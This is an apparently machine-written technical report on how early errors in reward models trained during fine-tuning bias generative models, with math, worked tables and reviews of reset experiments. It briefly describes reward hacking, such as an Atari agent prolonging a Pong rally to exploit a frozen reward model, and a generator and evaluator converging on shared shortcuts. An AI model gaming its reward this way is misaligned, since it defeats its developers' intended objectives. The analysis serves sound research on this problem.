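# Early-stage bias in reward models trained online, and its effect on the fine-tuning of generative models

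## Learning a reward model while the generator trains

Developers first train a generative model, such as a language model or an image diffusion model, to imitate a large body of data. They then usually fine-tune it, which means training it further so that its outputs do better by some standard they care about, such as whether people find an answer helpful or whether a proposed molecule is stable. The judgement of an output by that standard is the true reward. Getting this judgement at every training step would take too much of people's attention or laboratory time, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict it. They use the reward model's scores to train the generative model, which is called the generator or, in reinforcement learning, the policy.

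Often the reward model is fully trained before the generator's fine-tuning starts. In other systems, the two train in the same run, and the reward model learns from the generator's own samples. Early in the run, the reward model has trained on very little data, but the generator is already being trained on its scores. The resulting errors have no standard name, so this report calls them early-stage bias.

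The modern form of this joint training comes from work on games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on Atari games and locomotion tasks. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' behavior during training, and a learned reward model scored the rest.

### From comparisons to scores

People find it easier to compare two things consistently than to rate one thing consistently, so the usual training data are pairs. A language model writes two answers to the same question, A and B, and a person picks the better one. The reward model r gives each answer a number, and the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, turns the two numbers into a predicted choice:

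P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))]

Similarly, the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the Bradley–Terry loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice.

Suppose r(A) = 1.2 and r(B) = 0.2. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that the person prefers A is about 0.73. If the person picks A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, and training widens the gap slightly. If the person picks B, the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31, and training narrows the gap, with a gradient about 2.7 times as large.

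The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change the result. This is why Christiano's team rescaled the scores before using them. A label also doesn't record why the person made the choice. If A was both longer and more accurate than B, choosing A is equally consistent with a reward model that scores accuracy and one that scores length. With few labels, many different reward functions fit the data, a problem that Verma and Kambhampati (2023) call degeneracy in *Data Driven Reward Initialization for Preference based Reinforcement Learning*. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) warn that models trained on pairs are prone to attribute reward to the wrong feature, because each comparison provides so little information.

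When the true reward is a number, such as a measured property of a molecule, ordinary regression on the measurements replaces the Bradley–Terry loss. The rest of the procedure stays the same.

### Fine-tuning against the score

A generator that simply maximised the score could drift into outputs that no longer resemble language or images at all. Developers therefore charge it for moving. The standard objective is to choose the generator π that maximises

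E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is the prompt, y is an output drawn from π, and E is the average over both. The reference model π₀ is usually a copy of the generator from before fine-tuning. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the generator's distribution of outputs has moved from the reference model's, and is zero if the two are the same. The number β sets how heavily this movement is penalized.

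This objective has an exact solution. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives it for diffusion models, and it has the same form for language models. The best generator multiplies each output's original probability by exp(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If the untuned model is equally likely to write two answers whose scores differ by one point, then at β = 1 the higher-scored answer gets 73% of their combined probability. At β = 0.1 it is about 22,000 times as likely as the other.

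Errors go through the same exponential. If the reward model overrates an answer by half a point and β is 0.1, the odds of that answer rise by a factor of about 150 for no good reason. The penalty limits how far the generator goes, but it cannot tell a deserved score from a mistaken one. (Actual training approaches this solution gradually and may stop well short of it.)

### One online run

With online reward training, a run goes as follows.

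1. The generator produces a batch of outputs. On the first pass this is the untuned generator.
2. People judge some of these outputs, or an experiment does, or a larger model that stands in for people.
3. The reward model trains on the labels gathered so far.
4. The generator trains against the updated reward model, which scores many more outputs than anyone has labelled.
5. The changed generator produces the next batch, and the cycle repeats.

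The generic algorithm in Kaufmann's survey learns a reward model while the generator trains, starting from randomly generated behaviour. Christiano and colleagues ran the parts in parallel. Human judges received clips of the agent's behaviour, the reward model trained on their judgements, and the agent received the updated reward parameters.

In their schedule, a quarter of all comparisons on the robot tasks came from a randomly initialised policy, before the agent had learned anything. On Atari, 500 comparisons did, out of 5,500 in the runs with human judges. The labelling rate then fell over the run, as a compromise between having a good reward model from the start and saving labels for behaviour that had not yet appeared. The Atari reward model also trained only on the latest 3,000 labels, so that new labels would have enough influence. The first 500 labels had therefore left its training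 data before the end of a full run, but what the agent had learned from them may have persisted.

When the reward model and the generator train together, an output that scored high earlier may score low later. Christiano's team chose policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust the policy directly, partly because they work well with a changing reward. On the robot tasks, the team also tuned a bonus for varied behaviour so that the agent would keep exploring as the reward changed.

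### Fixed, in rounds, or continuous

The word "online" causes much confusion here. Many fine-tuning algorithms, including the widely used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), draw fresh samples from the current generator at every step, and researchers call this online reinforcement learning even if the reward model never changes. Early-stage bias depends on whether the reward model itself keeps learning, and on where its training samples come from.

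In offline reward training, developers collect labels, train the reward model, and freeze it before fine-tuning the generator. A fixed reward model also has errors, but they exist before fine-tuning starts and last for the whole run.

Other developers work in rounds. They label a batch of samples, retrain the reward model, keep it fixed while the generator trains for a long time, then sample again. This suits laboratory work, where results come back in batches; Uehara's tutorial describes such a "lab-in-the-loop" procedure for diffusion models. It also suits robotics. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) alternates between adapting the reward model on newly recorded attempts and training the robot's policy against it, and reports steady improvement across rounds even though early attempts are often poor.

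Continuous updating shortens the interval between updates to a few training steps or a single one. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) does this for language models, training the reward model during fine-tuning on the Bradley–Terry loss plus a second term. The reward model also takes the generator's internal activations as input, so that its scores can follow the generator as it changes, and the weight on this input grows over the run. The order of updating and scoring within a step can also matter. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), the generator writes critiques of other models' answers and a reward model grades the critiques. At each iteration, the reward model updates before it scores the remaining data, because one trained only on the initial critiques may misjudge later ones.

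It is unclear which of the two online arrangements is more vulnerable to early errors in the reward model. When training proceeds in rounds, the generator is trained on the first reward model's mistakes for the whole first round, but that model was trained on a full batch of labels. With continuous updating, a mistaken score can change at the next step, but the first few updates may rest on a handful of labels. Much depends on the size of the first batch and how far the generator moves before the next one.

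### Why developers accepted a moving reward model

A fixed reward model would avoid all of this, but developers gave it up because its predictions can become unreliable as the generator changes. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) point out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that machine-learning models typically make meaningful predictions only on inputs like those they trained on. The better fine-tuning works, the further the generator's outputs move from the ones that people labelled.

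The exponential in the solution above makes this problem worse. Fine-tuning multiplies the probability of high-scoring outputs, so the reward model's accuracy matters most on those outputs, which may be rare in its training data. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) formalizes this by showing that the reward model learns under the reference distribution but is evaluated under one weighted exponentially towards the outputs the tuned generator is more likely to produce.

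If the reward model is frozen, nobody can correct the loopholes the generator finds. An Atari agent trained this way sometimes learned to keep a Pong rally going indefinitely instead of scoring. Fresh labels on the generator's current behaviour let people notice such a trick and rate it lower. This is Leike and colleagues' main argument for online feedback. The argument holds only if the labels keep coming from outside the training loop. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn that a generator and evaluator that adapt mainly to each other can settle on shared shortcuts.

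### The least informed reward model goes first

Online training corrects the reward model's errors gradually, so it helps least at the start of a run. The reward model has the fewest labels then, all on outputs the generator produced before fine-tuning. Its scores still determine the direction of the generator's first updates, and those updates affect which outputs people label next.

In their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model for 200 passes over the initial labels before the agent started learning, to make it less likely that the agent would end up "irreversibly learning a bad policy". None of their published ablations removes this precaution, so it is not known how often the failure would have happened without it.

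Verma and Kambhampati came closer to testing this directly. They used small gridworlds, in which an agent starts in the top left corner and should reach the bottom right, and a program supplied the preference labels. A freshly initialised reward network gave the squares uneven scores, with arbitrarily placed peaks. They write that these scores "heavily bias the sampled trajectories" sent for labelling. Agents whose random starting scores happened to favour moving towards the goal did significantly better than agents whose scores favoured other directions, even though, as they note, one would expect training to remove the initial bias.

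In that experiment, the error was in the reward model and existed before the first label arrived. It is less clear how far the result applies to generative models, because the worlds had only 49 and 225 squares and the performance curves average only three runs. A language reward model also usually starts from a pretrained language model, which gives it a far better first guess than random weights would. That guess can still be wrong in a consistent direction, which is the case that matters for generative models.

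### What counts as early-stage bias

Early-stage bias is a systematic error in the reward model caused by the few, unrepresentative samples at the start of a run. Suppose an untuned chatbot's accurate answers happen to be its long ones. Fifty people compare pairs of answers and pick the accurate one every time, but the reward model learns to score length. Every label is correct, and the error is not random noise, because it consistently favours long answers. If the first batch had included a few short, accurate answers, the reward model would not have learned this error. An error counts as early-stage bias if different or more early samples would remove it. The gridworld result is closely related but does not strictly fit this definition, because its initial error came from random weights and only later affected the samples.

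The definition also requires the error to be in the reward model. A run can instead start badly because the generator narrows its outputs too soon or because the critic is wrong. The critic is an extra network that many reinforcement learning algorithms train to predict future reward, which makes the updates steadier. From outside, these problems look the same as an error in the reward model, but a better reward model would not fix them.

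Overoptimisation is the stage of training, typically late, at which the reward model's score keeps rising while the true reward falls. Wang and colleagues describe high scores as matching real quality early in training, then diverging from it once strong optimisation has pushed the generator into regions that the reward model's data barely covered. This can happen even with a reward model that was trained on plenty of data and fixed in advance. Early-stage bias, by contrast, is present from the first updates, before much optimisation has happened, though it may well make overoptimisation start sooner by giving the generator an easy error to exploit.

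Reward models can also learn bias that is already in the labels. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) tests whether a reward model's preference changes when a short phrase naming a demographic group precedes a response. The bias appeared in every model architecture tested, which suggests that the reward models had learned it from the preference data. More labels from the same source would only reinforce this kind of error. By contrast, more labels should weaken the chatbot's preference for length, provided that the chatbot still writes some short answers for people to compare and that the reward model has not already developed primacy bias, a network's tendency to overfit its first data and learn less from later data.

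## How an early reward error reaches the generator and why it can last

An error in the reward model reaches the generator at the next update, but it need not do lasting harm. An error that came from fifty unlucky samples ought to fade once five thousand better ones have joined them. For the error to matter at the end of the run, something has to preserve it. There are four candidates:

- The reward model's training data still contain too many early samples.
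- The reward model's weights have overfitted the early samples, so it learns little from later ones.
- The generator has stopped producing the outputs whose labels would expose the error.
- The reward model has recovered, but the generator's own weights still carry what the old scores taught it.

These can occur together, and each needs a different remedy.

### Old data and old weights

If a developer collects equal batches and pools them, the first batch makes up half of the data in round two and a quarter in round four, so its influence shrinks but never quite disappears. Extra labels don't always remove it. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that the best-fitting reward model depends on which generator produced the comparisons, even with unlimited data. People may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no single score per output can reproduce that, so the fit favours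 the pairs that turn up most often.

There is little evidence that old data do much damage in practice, though. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, retrained a reward model in each of four rounds of language-model fine-tuning. Pooling the labels from every round worked better than using only the newest, so the early samples were still useful even though they were out of date.

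Overfitted weights are a separate problem, which can occur even when the data is good. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) updated an agent 100,000 times on its first 100 data points. The agent never recovered, even after almost a million new data points. In another experiment, a fresh network learned quickly from the data that a failing agent had collected, so the problem was in the failing agent's weights. These experiments tested a policy and its critic, so it is an inference that a reward model would suffer as badly.

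Developers can prevent this problem between rounds by restarting the reward model from the same checkpoint each time, as Wolf's team did. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) do this in one of the methods they compare in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, but their continuously updated method does not restart the reward model.

### When the generator stops producing the evidence

The KL-penalised objective from the previous section shows how evidence can disappear. For a single prompt, write x for an output, p(x) for its probability under the tuned generator and p_ref(x) for its probability under the reference model. At the objective's maximum, moving a little probability from one output to another gains nothing, so r(x) − β·ln[p(x)/p_ref(x)] must have the same value for every output. Rearranging gives

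p(x) ∝ p_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

If the reward model underrates an output by δ, the generator's odds of producing it fall by a factor of exp(δ/β), and the output will receive fewer labels in the next batch.

Take an invented prompt with three possible outputs and β = 0.1. The last three columns give each output's probability after fine-tuning.

| Output | Reference probability | True reward | All scores correct | C wrongly scored 0 | A wrongly scored 0.9 |
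|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.5 | 13.0% | 36.7% | 89.1% |
| B | 38% | 0.6 | 22.4% | 63.3% | 2.8% |
| C | 2% | 1.0 | 64.5% | 0.008% | 8.1% |
| Average true reward | 0.548 | | 0.845 | 0.563 | 0.543 |

With correct scores, C changes from a rare output to the most common one, at about 64.5%. Suppose instead that C appeared once in the first batch and the labeller made a mistake, so the reward model's estimate for C is 0. C then falls to about 0.008% of outputs. The next 1,000 samples would contain it 0.08 times on average, compared with about 20 times from the untuned generator. A developer would need about 12,000 samples on average to see C once, so in practice nothing corrects the score.

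A developer would also see no sign of the error. The average true reward has risen from 0.548 to 0.563, and the reward model is correct on 99.99% of the generator's current output. Tested on fresh samples from the generator, the reward model would look nearly perfect.

Smaller errors are corrected as new labels come in. Had the reward model scored C at 0.5 instead of 0, C would appear about 12 times in 1,000 samples, and the labels would bring its score back up. The dangerous errors are those several times larger than β, on outputs that were rare to begin with. Raising β helps, but it also weakens the effect of correct scores. With β = 0.5, C would still appear about seven times in 1,000 samples despite its score of 0, but correct scores would then raise its share of samples to only 4.9%.

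The example treats each output's score as a separate number. A real reward model computes scores from features that many outputs share, so a good label on an output similar to C can raise C's score even if the generator never produces C. But shared features can also spread one early mistake across a whole style of answer. If the generator then stops producing that style, it also stops producing the similar outputs whose labels could have raised C's score.

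Researchers call this problem passive exploration, meaning that the samples vary only because of the generator's own randomness. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) notes that passive sampling may never find the best output if the generator is unlikely to produce it. One response is to add an optimism bonus that raises the scores of poorly covered outputs, as Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024) do in *Feedback Efficient Online Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*. Pessimistic reward ensembles instead lower those scores, which could make C harder to recover.

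### Overestimates and underestimates

If the reward model instead overrates A, scoring it at 0.9 rather than 0.5, and scores B and C correctly, A rises to about 89% of the generator's output. The average true reward drops to 0.543, slightly below that of the untuned generator, which makes this the more harmful error for that round. But A now makes up about 891 of the next 1,000 samples, so labellers judge it repeatedly and its score falls back towards 0.5. The next optimum then puts C back at 64.5%.

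Fresh labels therefore correct overestimates more readily than underestimates. An overestimate multiplies the samples that would expose it, and an underestimate removes them.

The idea predates the fine-tuning of language models. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and would never sit on any stove again, even a cold one. They argued that learners who repeat what has worked become biased against options that at first look worse than they are.

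Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that a learner can come to underestimate an option by sampling it less after poor results, even without avoiding it altogether. In his example, the payoffs average zero with a standard deviation of 1. The learner draws two, then draws ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. If the first average is +1, the ten new draws bring the expected final average down to 1/6. If it is −1, the single new draw brings the expected final average up only to −2/3. Over many learners, the final estimate averages −0.141, and about 59% of learners end below zero, even though they all simply averaged their draws.

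In Denrell's analysis, a Bayesian learner, who accounts for the amount of evidence, has no bias on average, though most such learners still end up with an underestimate. The bias of plain averages vanishes as samples accumulate, but relevant samples accumulate slowly when the output in question appears once in 12,000.

The same result holds for bandits, problems in which a learner chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) proves it for algorithms that favour the options with the best results so far. If an option's early results are unluckily low, the learner chooses it less often and its estimate stays too low, whereas an option with lucky early results keeps being chosen until its estimate falls back towards the true value. However, *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) shows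 that stopping when results look good, or picking the option that looks best, biases the estimate upwards, so the net error can have either sign. A developer who keeps the checkpoint with the highest reward score is doing both. Underestimates are therefore mainly a concern for outputs the generator has abandoned, and the scores of the outputs it settled on may well be too high.

Denrell and March found that slower or less precise adaptation makes a learner less likely to reject a good option too early but more likely to persist with a bad one. Raising β in the three-output example has the same two effects.

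### Where correction fails

The reward model corrects its overestimate of output A only if it receives new true labels. If the new labels come from a model with the same error, the labels for all 891 samples of A repeat it.

The generator also has to keep some diversity, particularly if labellers compare outputs in pairs. With A at 89%, about 397 of 500 random pairs contain two A outputs, which give no information about A's score relative to the others. About 97 pairs compare A with B or C. If A made up 99.9% of outputs, only one pair in 500 would do so. An overestimate of A can therefore persist if it shifts the generator far enough toward A, because too few comparisons remain to correct it.

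Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, point out that even a mediocre answer wins almost every comparison with a much worse one. Some online methods take the second answer in each pair from the old reference model. As the generator improves, it wins almost all of these comparisons, so they give little guidance on how to improve further.

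Some robot experiments challenge the asymmetry more seriously, because an overestimate persisted despite a steady supply of fresh labels. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on simulated tasks, including feeding a patient with a spoon. In nearly all the example runs, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to score runs by the signed distance between spoon and mouth, which keeps falling as the spoon passes the mouth and moves behind the patient's head. The model had trained on 52,326 comparisons and picked the better run in 97.6% of test pairs. The policy trained on it succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 99% for a policy trained on the true reward.

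The team then tried online labels. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten runs from the latest policy, labelled them against each other and against the original runs, and continued training both the reward model and the policy. Test error stayed very low, but the policy still performed poorly. The reward model's error came from how the team had generated the first runs, and it lasted even after they added data from the latest policy. The reason is unclear from the experiment. Ten new runs a round may have been too few against a large initial set, or the weights of the reward model or the policy may have been hard to change. The experiment does show that frequent sampling makes correction more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

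### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

So far every reward error has looked like a loss. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that some errors make no difference and that others speed up training. They study policy gradient, the family of algorithms that includes PPO, in a simplified setting with one prompt, a fixed reward function, exact gradients and vanishingly small steps. There is no KL penalty. A generator of this kind keeps a number for each output, called a logit, which the softmax function turns into a probability. If the outputs' features are unrelated to each other, each logit changes at the rate

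p(x) · [r(x) − V]

where V is the generator's current average score. An output gains ground if it scores above average, and it gains faster if it is already common.

Many errors are harmless by this rule. If the reward model scores a bad output below the starting average, that output generally gains no probability, so the size of the error hardly matters. The paper makes an exception for the best output. The three-output example shows why, since the best output, C, is wrongly scored 0, well below the average.

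They also prove that errors on very improbable outputs barely change the course of training, compared with training on the true reward for the same length of time. This is consistent with the example, where the harmful error was on an output with a probability of 2%, because the probability that counts as small enough shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. Underrating C is harmless if the generator would not have had time to reach C anyway.

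Some reward errors are helpful because outputs of middling reward can delay the generator's progress towards the best one. In the example, B is such an output. Even with every score correct, B's logit starts rising at 0.38 × (0.6 − 0.548), or about 0.020, while C's rises at 0.02 × (1.0 − 0.548), or about 0.009. C has a much higher reward, but B gains about twice as fast because it is far more common. If the best output is rare enough, the generator puts nearly all its probability on the middling one. Training then stalls because the gradient almost vanishes, as every output either scores close to the average or is too rare to contribute much. The paper proves that this delay can be arbitrarily long. If the reward model had wrongly given the middling output the lowest score, the generator would have moved straight towards the best one.

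In simulations with rewards of 1 for the best output, 0.8 for the middling one and −1 for the rest, the generator first settled on the middling output and stagnated. When the middling output also scored −1, the generator went directly to the best one. Training took longer in the first case, and the gap grew as the best output became rarer. The proven slowdown is modest in relative terms, though. Making the best output a million times rarer raises the guaranteed ratio between the two training times by a factor of only about three.

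The theorem has a harmful counterpart for early-stage bias. If the reward model gives a bad but common output a middling score, the generator can stall at that output, even though others always score higher. An early reward model has trained on exactly such outputs, the ones the untuned generator produces most. New labels may soon lower the score, but a generator that has already concentrated on one output produces few alternatives to move towards. The asymmetry between overestimates and underestimates describes how the reward model recovers, but the generator may recover much later or not at all.

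There is some evidence that generators keep such damage. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, a generator that started each round from the previous round's weights could not recover once it had overoptimised, even with a reward model retrained every round. Restarting from the untuned generator was the most robust choice.

Asghari and colleagues report that earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed. Their own generator learns from the predicted chance that one answer beats another, minus one half. Adding a small positive constant to this signal prevented the collapse. Since this changed only the generator's update rule, the collapse probably came from that rule and not from the reward model. In both cases the collapse followed a period of successful training, so neither is evidence of damage from the first few samples.

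The theory has had mixed success with real language models. Shang's team fine-tuned four small models with each of 13 reward models. The usual measure of a reward model is how often it ranks the better answer first. A version of this measure that ignored the probably harmless errors typically predicted the final results better, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to improbable answers did not consistently help.

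A second experiment fits the theory more closely. The team trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to satisfy two constraints at once. When one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while giving credit only when it satisfied both could lead it to learn both.

All of these reward functions stayed fixed during training, so the theory does not cover a reward model that is updated during training. An error's category also depends on the generator. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that different reward models are better for different starting generators, partly because a reward model that gives clearly different scores to one generator's outputs may give nearly equal scores to another's. A mistake about C could therefore be harmless in the first hundred steps and harmful later, once the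 generator has become more likely to produce C.

### The experiment that would isolate early-stage bias

A direct test would vary only the reward model's first training samples. The experimenters would draw, say, ten first batches of equal size from the same untuned generator, label them by the same rule, and train a separate reward model on each, starting from the same weights. After that, every run would use the same prompts, label budget, update schedule and random seeds. Later samples would still differ because the generators would differ, but that is part of the effect under study. The experimenters would then compare the final generators on the true reward.

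Researchers would also need to know how much the results vary for reasons unrelated to the first batch. They could run each first batch several times with different random seeds, then split the total variance into the average variance among runs that share a first batch and the variance between the batches' averages. Only the variance between averages beyond what the seeds alone would produce counts as an effect of the first batch. If that effect is early-stage bias, it should shrink in further runs with a much larger first batch.

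Experimenters could use the same runs to find out why the error persists. Towards the end, they could train a fresh reward model on all the data, train another without the first batch, collect labels for new samples from the untuned generator, or restart the generator on the final reward model. Whichever step closed the gap would point to the cause. None of this would be especially difficult if a larger model replaced the human judges.

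No published study appears to have isolated the effect of early reward errors on a generative model. In the closest work, Verma and Kambhampati varied the reward model's starting weights in a gridworld but did not control its first samples separately. They also trained the reward network, before any labels arrived, to give every visited square the same nonzero score. Results then varied much less between runs and were better on average. Setting all the weights to zero also reduced the variation, but the results were poor, so equal starting scores can't fully explain the improvement.

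Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning*, studied a different question with statistics that would suit this one. They trained three versions of an initial language model with different random seeds, then ran the last stage of training three times from each. Their formula for the total variance has the two parts described above, but they report only the sum. They varied the initial generator rather than the reward model's first samples, and they stopped after one round, before any early error could have fed back.

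Researchers have run similar tests in active learning, where an algorithm picks which examples people should label next. In *On Initial Pools for Deep Active Learning*, Chandra, Desai and colleagues (2020) tried different ways of choosing the first labelled set and found no conclusive long-run benefit over choosing it at random. The first set seems to matter more when the labelling budget is small. *A Simple Baseline for Low-Budget Active Learning* (2021) reports that random sampling sometimes beat methods that choose examples to label step by step, and that those methods improved with a larger or better-chosen first set.

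By analogy with active learning, early-stage bias should matter most where labels are scarce, as in laboratory work. The danger is probably greater with a generator, because it can stop producing the examples that the reward model scores wrongly, whereas in active learning unlabelled examples stay in the pool however wrong the model's predictions are.

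## Two tests from reinforcement learning: resetting networks and training a second policy

Researchers who train robot and game-playing agents have two tests for parts of the same problem, both simpler than the controlled experiment described above. In a reset test, they reinitialise some of a network's weights partway through a run and keep the data it has collected. If learning improves, the data were good enough to learn from and the old weights were impeding learning. In a relearning test, they freeze the reward model at the end of a run and train a new policy on it from scratch. If the new policy fails where the original succeeded, the reward model is worse than the original policy's behaviour suggested.

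### Resetting the agent

The term "primacy bias" comes from psychology, where it describes people's habit of generalising from the first facts they hear and paying less attention to later ones. Nikishin and colleagues applied it to reinforcement learning. They blame the bias partly on the replay buffer, the store of past experience from which many agents draw their training data. If the buffer grows by one item per step and the agent samples it uniformly, then by step N the agent has trained on an item from step i in proportion to

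1/i + 1/(i+1) + … + 1/N ≈ ln(N/i)

After a million steps, the agent has trained on an item from step 1,000 about ten times as often as on one from step 500,000. A reward model can develop a similar imbalance if it keeps its weights between rounds and makes one pass over all the labels collected so far in each round. By the end of round ten, it has trained ten times on the first batch and once on the last.

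The 100,000 early updates described above were deliberately extreme, but learning also failed under much milder settings. The failing agent whose data was later used to successfully train a fresh network had made only nine updates per step, compared with the default of one.

As a remedy, the team reinitialised part or all of the agent at regular intervals and kept the replay buffer. They tried this on SPR, which plays Atari games, and on SAC and DrQ, which control simulated robots. They reset only the final layer for SPR, the last three of seven layers for DrQ, and the whole agent for SAC. The table gives the average over the middle half of the runs, with 95% intervals, at the best settings the team found for each version.

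| Algorithm | Benchmark | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | Atari 100k | 0.380 (0.36–0.39) | 0.478 (0.46–0.51) |
| SAC | DeepMind Control | 501 (389–609) | 656 (549–753) |
| DrQ | DeepMind Control | 569 (475–662) | 762 (704–815) |

Resets helped most when agents trained heavily on their data, more than doubling SAC's score at 32 updates per step. Emptying the replay buffer at each reset severely hurt performance, so the old data were still useful. Resets also worked when they restored the same random starting weights, so the problem came from training and not from an unlucky start. In Verma and Kambhampati's gridworld, by contrast, the random starting weights themselves caused the error.

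These results don't prove that early data in particular caused the failures. A reset also erases what the weights learned from late data, and some of the failures that resets fixed had another plausible cause. The critics in these agents learn partly from their own predictions, and on one walking task a critic's predicted values grew far too large and stayed that way for hundreds of thousands of steps. This overestimation could start at any point in a run. The experiment with 100,000 early updates is better evidence because it changed only how many updates the agent made on its first data, but a complete test would also give another agent the same 100,000 extra updates late in the run.

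### Resetting a learned model of the world

The critic in those experiments is a poor substitute for a reward model, because a reward model's labels come from outside and don't depend on its own predictions. The closest analogue is a world model, a network that learns from real experience to predict what the environment will do next. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent trains mostly on experience that the world model generates. As with a reward model and a generator, one network learns from scarce real data and supplies most of the training signal for another.

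Qiao, Lyu and Li (2023), in *Mind the Model, Not the Agent*, found that the bias in model-based reinforcement learning lies mainly in the world model. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, resetting the agent restored SAC's performance at 32 updates per step but harmed MBPO, a model-based algorithm. MBPO normally updates its world model once every 250 steps. Doubling that rate made little difference, but updating five or ten times as often clearly lowered performance, even though the fastest rate was only one update every 25 steps. The agent kept improving as its updates rose well above one per step, and its performance began to decline only at about 80 per step.

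They attribute this to the world model giving the agent plentiful, slightly noisy data, which are hard to overfit, while the world model trains only on the real data. If the same holds for reward models, a generator that trains on thousands of freshly scored outputs is less likely to overfit than a reward model that makes many passes over a few hundred labels.

The team then reset half of the world model's hidden layers every 20,000 steps. At ten times the usual update rate, this improved results on three of four robot tasks and made the world model more accurate late in training. The benefit was much smaller for DreamerV2, another model-based algorithm. Its score over 20 control tasks rose from 762 to 783, with heavily overlapping intervals. MBPO's world model was already an ensemble of seven networks, so using several networks did not prevent the bias. Reward ensembles may not prevent it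 either, because their members also share most of their early data.

One of these experiments changed the first samples directly. MBPO normally starts a run by filling its buffer with data from a random policy. Qiao and colleagues instead used data from an agent saved from a failed run, and left the world model's update rate at ten times the default. The new agent learned faster and finished with a higher return, and its world model made smaller errors. The researchers wanted to show that the failed run's data were usable. The experiment also shows that changing the first samples can still affect results at the end of training, although it covered only one task with five runs.

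### A diffusion model with an overfitted critic

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, applied resets to image generation. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step. Their model used 50 steps. The reward model scores only the finished image, so the generator gets no separate signal for each step. Their method, TDPO-R, trains a critic alongside the generator to provide that signal.

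Write c for the prompt, x_t for the partly denoised image at step t, x₀ for the finished image and R for the reward model. The critic V looks at the partly denoised image and predicts the finished image's score. Its training minimises

[V(x_t, c) − R(x₀, c)]²

and the generator's signal at step t is

R(x₀, c) − V(x_t, c)

If the finished image scores 6.5 and the critic predicted 6.0, the step gets +0.5. If the critic predicted 6.8, the step gets −0.3. An error in the critic can therefore reward or punish the wrong steps even when the reward model scores every finished image correctly.

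The team next measured how strongly each of the critic's neurons responds by dividing its average output by the average for its layer. They called a neuron dormant if the result was zero, meaning it gave no output for any image, and active otherwise. Earlier researchers had regarded dormant neurons as lost capacity and reset them to restore it. Here, resetting the dormant neurons made overoptimisation worse. Resetting the entire critic also made it worse, but by less. Resetting only the active neurons, every ten epochs, reduced it. The team concluded that primacy bias is in the active neurons and that the dormant ones protect against overoptimisation.

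To measure overoptimisation, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 on one reward model and scored the images with another. In one test, they trained the generator on a predictor of aesthetic quality, using 45 animal names as prompts, and scored the results with ImageReward, a model of human preferences. At similar aesthetic scores, TDPO-R's images had higher ImageReward scores than those from two earlier methods, DDPO and AlignProp. The same was true for eight animals absent from training. At an aesthetic score of about 7, DDPO's images had converged on similar sunlight and grassy backgrounds, even for "shark" and "fish", while TDPO-R's stayed more varied. They published these comparisons as curves without a table of scores, and their settings list a single random seed, so the size and reliability of the gain are uncertain.

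*Confronting Reward Overoptimization* used existing reward models and kept them fixed, so early samples from the run could not have caused any of their errors. The bias it describes was in the critic. The paper is easy to misread on this point, and a 2025 survey, *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*, places the bias "in reward-model neurons".

The critic's problem was also probably not overfitting to early data. Resetting the whole critic should have removed such overfitting at least as thoroughly as resetting part of it, yet it made matters worse. TDPO-R also keeps no replay buffer, so a reset critic relearns only from new images, and any benefit could come just as easily from dropping old data as from dropping old weights. A simpler possible explanation is that the critic did less damage because it had less capacity to fit the reward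 model's quirks. Resetting the active neurons sharply increased the share of dormant ones, and those neurons stayed dormant.

### A language model trained 200 times on one batch

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay*, repeated the heavy early training on a language model. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the generator on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. DPO uses the Bradley–Terry loss from the first section, but in place of a reward model's score for an answer y it puts

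β · ln[π(y) / π₀(y)]

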